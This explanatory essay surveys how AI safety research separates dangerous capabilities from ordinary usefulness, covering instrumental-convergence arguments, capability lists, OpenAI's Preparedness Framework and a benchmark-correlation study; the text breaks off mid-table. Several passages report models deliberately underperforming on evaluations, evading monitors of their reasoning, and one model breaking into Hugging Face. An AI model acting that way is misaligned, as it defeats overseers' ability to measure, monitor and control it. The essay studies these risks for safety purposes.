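# Dangerous capabilities and ordinary usefulness in language models: how researchers tell them apart

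## What the distinction is and why it was drawn

In AI safety research, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help cause extreme harm, whether someone misuses the model or the model acts against its developers' intentions. Ordinary usefulness is how much a model helps people with legitimate everyday tasks, such as making spreadsheets, at the quality and reliability they need. Researchers separate the two because companies improve their models constantly, and only some improvements, such as greater skill at breaking into computer networks, change how much damage a model could do.

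"Extreme" means roughly thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or worse. Researchers call the worst outcomes, human extinction and the permanent loss of human control, existential risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses a higher threshold for deaths, in the tens of thousands.

### Models, agents and tests

A language model is a neural network, which is a large network of adjustable numerical connections. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text, then refine it with examples and feedback until it answers questions and follows instructions. On its own, it only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser and run it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next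 action. An agent can therefore log in and cancel a hotel booking, while a chatbot without tools can only explain how to do it.

A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do. Evaluators might set it mathematics problems, or give it a practice server to break into, and score the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A model may fail a test it is competent to pass because the instructions were unclear or the tools didn't work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, also describe experiments in which models scored below their usual level after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. So "capability" here means what a model can do when testers draw out its best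 performance, and one poor score doesn't establish the limit of that capability.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when it acts on its own. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never tell one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

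Propensities are awkward to measure partly because the standard mathematical model of ability doesn't fit them. In item response theory, a statistical method familiar from school examinations, a test-taker has an ability θ and a question has a difficulty b. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and always rises with ability. More caution, however, can make success less likely, since an agent that manages money may do badly by being too timid as well as by being reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes a model in which success is likely when a propensity lies within a suitable band and less likely on either side of it. The standard ability curve is a special case of this model.

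Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a model performs a task it can do. Two models may both be able to read a doctor's handwriting, but one reads 99 notes in 100 correctly and the other only 70, and which 70 changes each time it is run.

Uplift is how much more a person or organisation can do with a model than with the tools otherwise available. Researchers measure it by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and the other with only a search engine, for example. If students with the model plan a laboratory experiment no better than students with the search engine, the model provides no uplift on that task, even if its answers sound expert.

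A dual-use skill serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software, which helps owners repair their programs and thieves break into them.

### Why self-improvement, resources and manipulation came first

The worry about particular abilities is older than chatbots. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The running example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's 2008 conference presentation, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

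Omohundro's argument starts from a system that picks whichever actions best serve its goal. A chess robot that makes its own algorithms more efficient does the work once and plays better from then on, so self-improvement serves its goal. The same would hold for a robot that folded laundry. More resources also help the chess robot, since computing power lets it search deeper and money buys chess books and tutors. The goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid harming people, so it could break into computers or rob banks to get those resources. Omohundro also doubted that developers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it, because a capable system would look for a way around the prohibition, for instance by building a second system to make the forbidden changes.

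In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro listed manipulation, along with trade, theft, domination and murder, as a means of getting resources that others hold. It was not one of the drives he described in 2008.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general pattern its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that some intermediate goals, such as better thinking and more resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. But an agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from becoming cleverer, and an agent among equally strong rivals may find expansion not worthwhile. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, while people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such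 as filing a tax return, without what we would call a drive to do it.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the system judges its actions by how well they serve some lasting goal. Omohundro expected this because a system able to rewrite itself would remove preferences that lead it in circles. If it preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it would keep travelling and use up its resources, and competitors could exploit it. This is a fair reason to expect self-modifying systems to become more consistent, but a much weaker reason to think that a model trained on human text has a lasting goal in the first place. The drives argument is therefore better for identifying abilities to watch than for predicting what any given model will do with them.

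Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* came at the matter from the side of ability: which skills would let a system prevail against human opposition? *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives six "cognitive superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, for improving the system's own intelligence
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
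- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for a takeover

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Self-improvement was special because it could produce the others. A system that was good at AI research but had poor social skills, for example, could use its research skills to improve its social skills. The last item on his list of skills that would help a machine take over the world is also what customers pay for.

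The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent machine's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but have never ruled them. His objection is a reason not to equate general intelligence with power, and if anything it strengthens the case for looking at specific skills. By 2023, Shevlane and colleagues were proposing tests of real models for nine dangerous capabilities, with separate tests for propensity.

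### Harm from competence and from incompetence

Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it is good at things. AI systems also do harm by being bad at things. A chatbot gives a patient a false answer about a medicine. A coding agent, told to tidy a company's customer database, deletes it. These are harms through incompetence, and better performance makes them rarer. An agent that breaks into the same database and sells the contents does harm through competence, and better performance makes it worse. (A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal belongs on the competence side, even though its developers blundered.)

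A model's incompetence can cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Even a small error rate can matter in a widely used service. If a service answers ten million questions a day and errs dangerously on one in ten thousand, it gives a thousand dangerous answers daily. Errors by agents are riskier because people have fewer chances to step in, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way at once. In a power grid or a financial market, such a failure could conceivably be extreme in scale.

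Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They give three conditions: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The agent that deleted the database had the access, but it did not hide the backups, copy itself to another server or talk the administrator out of restoring the data. Its owner can switch it off, and its next error is as likely to hinder it as to help it. An error becomes a loss of control only if something keeps defeating people's attempts to correct it, and that takes skill. The 19% figure is therefore a serious finding about medical chatbots, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an AI system could escape human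 control.

Shevlane and colleagues also had a practical reason to leave incompetence out of scope. Existing tests of accuracy and robustness were the most relevant ones for it, but misuse and misalignment required new kinds of tests.

### Four combinations

A model can have dangerous capability, everyday usefulness, both or neither. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Little dangerous capability | Serious dangerous capability |
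|---|---|---|
| Useful every day | A dependable invoice reader that extracts the supplier, amount and due date and flags the scans it can't read | A dependable software engineer that writes, tests and repairs programs, and can find and exploit serious flaws in other people's |
| Little everyday use | A small model that suggests product names, most of them already taken | An erratic agent that usually crashes or invents results, but sometimes finds a serious flaw in widely used software |

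The erratic agent is the cell people find hardest to believe in, but some arithmetic makes it more plausible. Suppose the agent finds a serious flaw in 1% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, so the agent can be very useful to an attacker who needs only one. Now suppose the invoice reader makes a mistake on 1% of invoices. The chance that it gets through 500 invoices without a mistake is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so it is not reliable enough for an accountant who needs a ledger without errors.

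An erratic agent can be a serious threat when failed attempts do little to set the attacker back. An attacker can test a suspected flaw on a private copy of the program and discard the attempts that fail. If each failure alerted the defenders, or if the attack required fifty steps in a row to go right, an erratic agent would be much less of a threat, and the danger would depend partly on the agent's reliability.

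It also matters whether one is classifying a product or the model inside it. A company could build its invoice reader on a small specialised model, or on a general model that can also hack at an expert level. The customer would see the same product either way, but the general model belongs in the top right-hand cell, and a thief would want it for its hacking ability. Shevlane and colleagues make the related point that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a seemingly low-risk setting.

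### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

The table shows that all four combinations make sense. It doesn't show how many real models fall in each cell, or whether a developer could move a model from one cell to another. The word "orthogonal", which means perpendicular in geometry, can lead readers to confuse these questions.

Two properties are conceptually independent if a system could have one without the other, and one coherent example is enough to show this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim of this type about intelligence and goals. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This does not show whether danger and usefulness are independent. Bostrom also limits the thesis, in a footnote, to logical possibility, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

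Statistical independence means that, across existing models, scores on one property do not predict scores on the other. To check it, researchers put many models through both sets of tests. The geometry is nearly literal here. Write down the two lists of scores, subtract each list's average from its entries, and treat the lists as vectors: they are perpendicular exactly when the correlation between them is zero. (Zero correlation excludes only a straight-line relation, so it is a little weaker than full independence.)

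Causal separability means that training can change one property while leaving the other nearly unchanged. To check this, researchers have to change one property and measure the other. For example, they might train a model to lose its knowledge of explosives and test its knowledge of chemistry before and after.

A single real model that has one property but lacks the other proves that the two are conceptually independent. Few other inferences about how two properties are related are valid. Knowledge of French and skill at arithmetic are different, yet marks in both may rise together across a school because some pupils study harder. Scores for poetry and chemistry might likewise rise together across language models merely because newer models had more data and computing power. Even if the correlation were very strong, a developer might still be able to remove a model's ability in chemistry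 and leave its ability in poetry intact.

The reverse mistake, concluding from unrelated scores that two abilities are separable, is easier to miss. Suppose every improvement in coding also improves hacking, but the developers of the strongest coding models train them to fail hacking tests. Coding and hacking scores could then be unrelated across models, even though the next developer to improve a model's coding would also improve its hacking. Separability may also hold in only one direction. A developer might be able to remove a model's hacking skill without hurting its coding, but unable to teach it better coding without also teaching it some hacking.

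Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether a general benchmark can stand in for a test of dangerous knowledge needs to know how closely the two scores correlate. A company that hopes to sell a model that programs very well but cannot break into a bank's computer systems needs the two abilities to be causally separable, and correlations cannot show whether they are.

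## Two rules for choosing which capabilities count as dangerous

Before evaluators can test a model for dangerous capabilities, they have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which models need extra safeguards, instead gives five criteria, and a capability counts only if it creates a risk that meets all five. A list is easier to test against, but criteria are easier to argue with because anyone can apply them to a new example and see whether the result is sensible.

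### Nine capabilities

Shevlane's co-authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the list reflects more than one company's view. The table shortens their descriptions of the nine capabilities. The ordinary uses on the right are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Capability | What the model could do | An ordinary use of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in systems, write code to exploit them and avoid detection once inside | Checking a company's own servers |
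| Deception | Construct believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what to withhold | Plotting a detective novel |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs and talk them into things they would not otherwise do | Encouraging a smoker to quit |
| Political strategy | Plan for an actor to gain and use influence among many others | Running a charity's campaign |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of existing weapons or help to build new ones | Vaccine research |
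| Long-horizon planning | Make plans of many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles or opponents | Organising a house move |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make the people who build them more productive | Building a spam filter |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell training, testing and real use apart | Telling a user which company made it |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, rent computers and run other AI systems there | Renting servers for an online shop |

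Most of these are offensive skills that help someone exert influence or threaten security. Situational awareness is included instead because it would help a misaligned system avoid human oversight. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test.

Shevlane and colleagues described the list as non-exhaustive. They deliberately left out "many generically useful capabilities", such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they acknowledged that these might help with both attacks and evasion. They also set aside harm from incompetence and structural risks, though they considered both important. Structural risks depend mostly on how AI interacts with society, and tests of a single model reveal little about them.

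The list came with a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. Suppose a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent but refuses 999 out of 1,000 such requests. Under this rule, the model is highly dangerous. Its refusals matter at the next step, when the developer has to show that the controls against misuse are strong enough and that the model will behave as intended.

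This order makes sense because it is easier to get around refusals than to remove knowledge. A thief who copies the model can retrain it to comply. If the model answers about one attempt in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, a user who rewords the request 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. For the same reason, OpenAI's evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses. The label therefore doesn't estimate how likely the harm is. Two equally capable models can both count as highly dangerous even if one usually refuses harmful requests and the other usually complies. That difference affects only how much the developer then has to do.

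The rule also applies to a model's capabilities taken together, since the riskiest scenarios combine several. Shevlane and colleagues add that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks. A model that is very bad at planning may therefore still be dangerous if its user does the planning.

### Why planning is on the list and browsing is not

Including long-horizon planning is hard to square with the decision to leave out generic skills, because legitimate projects need planning as much as crimes do. If general usefulness is enough to exclude a skill, planning should be excluded. Relevance to harm alone would not justify including planning but leaving out browsing, because an agent can hardly rent servers or order laboratory supplies without using the internet.

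Scarcity fits Shevlane and colleagues' choice of skills better than any contrast between useful and harmful ones, though they don't offer it as their reason. Calling the skills "offensive" doesn't explain the choice, since planning is not offensive in itself. The language models of early 2023 read text well but planned poorly, so a reading test would have given every leading model a high score, while a planning test could have shown which model was getting closer to being dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues also observe that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. If so, the difficulty of carrying out a long plan is part of what protects everyone else.

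A list of capabilities chosen because few models have them goes out of date, though. Once every leading model can plan, a planning test no longer separates them, and planning would drop off the list for the same reason reading was never on it. Evaluators would then take planning for granted, though it would be no less dangerous.

Other entries on the list also cover ordinary abilities. A good programming assistant makes the people who build AI more productive, which is part of the entry on AI development. Shevlane and colleagues count high scores in forecasting competitions on world affairs as a sign of skill at political strategy. Any chatbot that can name its maker has a little situational awareness. The entries are therefore subjects to test, and the danger depends on the level a model reaches. Shevlane and colleagues recommend tests that span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers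 can follow a model's progress towards a threshold, but they do not say where the thresholds should be.

Their scheme still accounts for browsing. They want evaluators to test models both with and without external tools, and to test again before a developer gives a released model new tools that could increase the risk. Adding a browser can make a harmless set of capabilities harmful. The omitted skills are therefore best read as part of the test conditions. Evaluators should measure skill at cyberattacks with the browser switched on, but they don't need a separate danger score for browsing.

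### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI dated version 2 of its framework 15 April 2025. Under it, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company adapted its criteria partly from a framework by Meta. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that is:

- **Plausible.** It must be possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
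- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The pathway leads to harm on the scale just defined.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as its example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of person.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

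OpenAI judges that three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, it sets a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing risk, and a Critical threshold, where a model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them while it is still in development.

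OpenAI also studies five "Research Categories", which it may promote later. They are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological capability, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Persuasion, which used to have its own category, is in neither group.

Shevlane's list contains skills, while OpenAI's criteria apply to risks, which makes it easier to separate dangerous planning from ordinary planning. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, so planning a wedding doesn't count, however many steps it has. The category has an awkward status because evaluators can't say how much autonomy is too much until they know which attack the model would be carrying out. Its main consequence therefore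 applies only if the model is already High or Critical in a Tracked Category, in which case OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

Biological weapons meet the "net new" criterion only because its wording covers who is acting as well as the outcome. Trained biologists could make dangerous pathogens long before chatbots existed, but a beginner who could not have done so in 2021 and can with a model is a new threat.

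The fixed date also matters because small increases in risk can add up. In an invented example, a beginner has a 1% chance of success with 2021 tools, and each new model adds two percentage points, so the chance is 21% after ten models. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never act, because each increase is small, even though the chance has risen 21-fold since 2021. OpenAI does let the baseline move when it decides on safeguards. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

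The reference to cost, however, makes the criterion very broad. Nearly any improvement that saves honest people time will also save some criminals time, and so make some harmful outcome cheaper than it was in 2021. Because "net new" can't exclude ordinary usefulness by itself, the framework relies mostly on the severity requirement to do so.

Version 2 still appeared to be in force in November 2026, although OpenAI had announced changes. In August, OpenAI suspected that its forthcoming Astra model was Critical for cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave these as reasons for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the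 Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite, whereas OpenAI used the word "evolve".

When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 update (version 2) as the framework it was applying. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists the same three Tracked Categories. Mowshowitz's newsletter review of that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes ratings on the same two levels. No successor to version 2 had surfaced by then.

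### Four improvements, five criteria

The next table applies OpenAI's criteria to four improvements. OpenAI made the judgments on AI research and weapons itself; those on factual errors and spreadsheets are what its criteria seem to imply.

| | Fewer factual errors | Better spreadsheet work | Automated AI research | Weapons advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | No: accuracy scores don't track severe harm | No: spreadsheet scores don't either | Yes | Yes for biological and chemical weapons, not yet for nuclear |
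| Severe | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | No | Perhaps: fraud gets a little cheaper | Yes | Yes, for beginners |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | No | No: people can correct the accounts | Yes, potentially irremediable | Yes |
| Result | Not tracked | Not tracked | Tracked | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological a Research Category |
| Whose verdict | Author's application of the criteria | Author's application of the criteria | OpenAI's | OpenAI's; the nuclear entry under "measurable" is an inference from its explanation |

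For AI research, OpenAI explicitly calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The other two entries in that column and the entries for biological and chemical weapons follow from its rule that a Tracked Category meets all five criteria.

Work that reduces a model's factual errors can also increase its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's biological tests include questions about how to troubleshoot laboratory processes, across five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release. A training run that makes a model more accurate about everything also makes it more accurate on those questions. A developer therefore can't skip the weapons tests just because its engineers were only trying to improve accuracy.

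OpenAI covers this case by treating general progress as a reason to test. The framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large capability gains. Engineers who only wanted to make a model better at spreadsheets could therefore still trigger tests of its biology and hacking abilities.

Automated AI research is an unusual case among the capabilities that qualify as dangerous, because the research itself injures nobody. OpenAI is concerned that AI capabilities could accelerate faster than people can track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. A test can measure how much a model speeds up research, but concluding that the speedup would lead to severe harm also requires an argument about how well human oversight would keep up. With biological weapons, there are fewer steps between what evaluators measure and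 the deaths they want to prevent.

The criteria can put a terrible harm in the lower group, as they do with nuclear weapons. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary expertise is secret, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is smaller, but the secrecy is not, because it limits what OpenAI's evaluators can check however large the risk is.

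The skills these criteria pick out need guarding, but they can still have ordinary value. OpenAI introduces each category with its benefits, such as cures from biology and better protection for computer systems. It also writes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

### The risks on the European list

Regulators count a different set of capabilities as dangerous. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it includes a list of "systemic" risks. OpenAI applies that list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which it wrote to satisfy both the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework covers four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss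 of control. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The two documents are nearly the same on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. The upper tiers in the newer one repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, but its bar for harm is much lower. OpenAI includes among systemic risks a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be far above that bar but far below the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. So a capability can count as dangerous under one document but not the other, even when there is no disagreement about what the model can do.

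The two rules differ more deeply in how they treat manipulation. The newer document includes it even though OpenAI has no tiers for it there, and the company argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. Under the five criteria, a risk that nobody can yet measure doesn't become a Tracked Category. Such a risk stays on the European list, and the developer has to make the uncomfortable but informative admission that the entry is mostly empty.

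In the loss-of-control category, ordinary usefulness again counts toward the danger. In OpenAI's middle tier, a model works about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can also reliably evade detection. The examples include dependably finishing whole software projects, which customers want, and hiding flaws well enough to survive expert review. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Combining the two abilities seems right in principle, because a model that hides its actions well but can't complete a long task has little chance of escaping control. The tiers would be easier to use if evaluators reported the two abilities separately, because a rise in dependable work alone calls for a different response from a rise in both.

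### Measuring how far a model shortens the path to harm

In 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, proposed another approach, which is to measure how far a model shortens a credible path to harm. Evaluators ask how much easier the model makes a particular attack, so they don't need to decide whether planning or browsing is a dangerous capability.

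In an invented example, an attack has five stages, and a beginner who reaches a stage has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A specialised model that makes one stage certain doubles this to about 6%. A generally helpful model that raises every stage to just 60% brings it to 0.6^5, or nearly 8%. The general model helps the attacker more, although nobody would put any of its small improvements on a list of dangerous capabilities.

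The same calculation can also show that a model isn't dangerous. If one stage is impossible because the attacker can't get the material, the result stays at zero however much the model helps with the other four. Researchers therefore have good reason to measure the whole path rather than add up alarming answers to separate questions.

OpenAI already uses something like the path-to-harm approach for biology. A model meets its High threshold if it gives beginners meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The approach is therefore more a way to put numbers on two of the five criteria, "plausible" and "net new", than an alternative to the whole set.

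It takes a lot of resources, though, because evaluators need people of the right skill level, a comparison group and a safe substitute for the real attack. Results for beginners also may not hold for experts. Shevlane and colleagues warn that publishing detailed results could show others which attacks are possible, and that someone could train a model on the test questions. Above all, somebody has to describe the path before evaluators can test it.

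### Threats nobody has named

Critics including Zvi Mowshowitz object that a list of named and measurable threats will miss the unnamed ones. This follows almost directly from the five criteria. If nobody has thought of a threat, nobody can identify its causal pathway or build a test for it, so it fails "plausible" and "measurable" however bad it would be.

Shevlane and colleagues concede the point in their list of limitations, writing that it is difficult to anticipate every route to extreme harm, especially for highly capable models that could find creative strategies of their own. They also give an example of a capability that went unnoticed in an existing model. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Any earlier test without that prompt would have underestimated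 what the model could already do.

OpenAI once had a procedure aimed at this gap. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary of the December 2023 version in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists identifying unknown risks among the framework's processes. Version 2 relies on a broad assessment of new capabilities, with advice from outside experts, and on periodic reviews of its categories. These may catch a new threat, but only after someone has noticed it.

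The reply is that a threshold has to be set on something measurable. OpenAI promises to hold back a model that reaches its High capability threshold until the safeguards are sufficient. A promise to hold back any model that seems worrying, without specifying how, would be much weaker, because a company under commercial pressure could always decide that a model wasn't worrying. Outsiders can also check published results against a stated threshold.

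This is a convincing defence of thresholds, but a weaker defence of using measurability to decide which threats get close attention. A company can watch for a threat, and pay people to look for it, without having a number that triggers a halt. OpenAI partly accepts this in its Research Categories.

Measurable threats have their own problems, because a model may distort the measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The testers had told the model to hide, so these results show what it can do, not what it usually does. Mowshowitz still considered this possibility when the later GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on some biological tests. A lower score might reflect less ability, chance variation or deliberate underperformance, and researchers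 can't tell which from the score alone.

One remedy is to treat a model as over a threshold when its developer cannot rule this out. OpenAI says it has sometimes done so. In August 2026 it took precautions with Astra because it could not yet rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and the September rating supported that caution. But this remedy works only when the threshold has already been defined.

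The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit the objection neatly. Hacking was already a named and measured category, so a longer list of threats would not have helped. Constantin reports OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's response partly covers unnamed threats, because it monitors conduct as well as capability. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its stronger models whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Automated investigators then look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A monitor can flag data theft even if nobody has worked out how it might lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly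 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The method still depends on the model leaving visible signs of its actions, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

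## Do dangerous knowledge and general ability rise together? A study of benchmark scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models that are better at ordinary tasks also know more about weapons. They collected scores for 26 chat models of the time on general benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and on benchmarks that claim to measure safety. They then checked whether the same models scored highest on both. The models' ranking on hazardous knowledge was nearly the same as their ranking on the general benchmarks.

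The paper's title is its term for passing off a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it gets more questions right on a truthfulness test, and announce that it has made AI safer.

### Improving safety more than ability

The idea behind the study comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to thinking about existential risks from AI. Both men later worked on the 2024 study. They argued that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and that researchers should try to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning.

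Suppose one team builds a better detector for strange behaviour in a model, and another team makes the model cleverer, so that it misunderstands fewer instructions. Both reduce some kind of accident. But companies were going to make their models cleverer anyway, and a cleverer model is also more useful to a criminal. Only the detector makes models safer at a given level of ability.

To apply this rule, researchers must know which safety scores would rise anyway as models improve. Ren and colleagues thought verbal arguments were a poor guide to this, so they measured it.

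### From a table of scores to a single number

They began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 general benchmarks. These included school mathematics problems, medical questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

Because tests differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores spread, the researchers standardised each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model on any test.

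Next they looked for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If z is a model's standardised score on a test and w is that test's weight, then

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Among the models that Ren and colleagues list, the scores range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

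The first component captured 70.8% of the variance, which is the total spread in the standardised scores. For 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, it captured 78.3%. If every pair of b tests had the same correlation r, the first component would capture (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. The average correlation between the general benchmarks was 0.675 for chat models, and with 12 tests the formula gives 70%. With 12 unrelated tests it would give about 8%. The 70.8% figure therefore mostly reflects the tendency of models that do well on one test to do well on the others. It doesn't establish that models have a single underlying general ability.

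### Five models by hand

The last step compares the models' capabilities scores with their scores on each safety benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models and not the size of the gaps between them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Take five invented models, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on three things.

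| Model | General ability | Hazardous knowledge | Squared difference from ability | Avoiding stereotypes | Squared difference from ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 14 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the total of the squared differences and n is the number of models. With five models the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. Hazardous knowledge therefore gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and avoiding stereotypes gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

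Five models are too few to learn much from the second number. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, 41 give a correlation of 0.3 or more, so an unrelated property would reach 0.3 or more by chance about a third of the time. Only five rankings give 0.9 or more.

Small samples have misled researchers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety tests for agents. The correlation between them was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

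### What the 2024 models showed

Ren and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are a stand-in for knowledge an attacker would want. They write correlations as percentages, so 81% means 0.81, and they reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model. A model therefore scores higher on WMDP by knowing less, and a correlation of −88% with general capability means that more capable models tend to know more.

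| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Less hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Less hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
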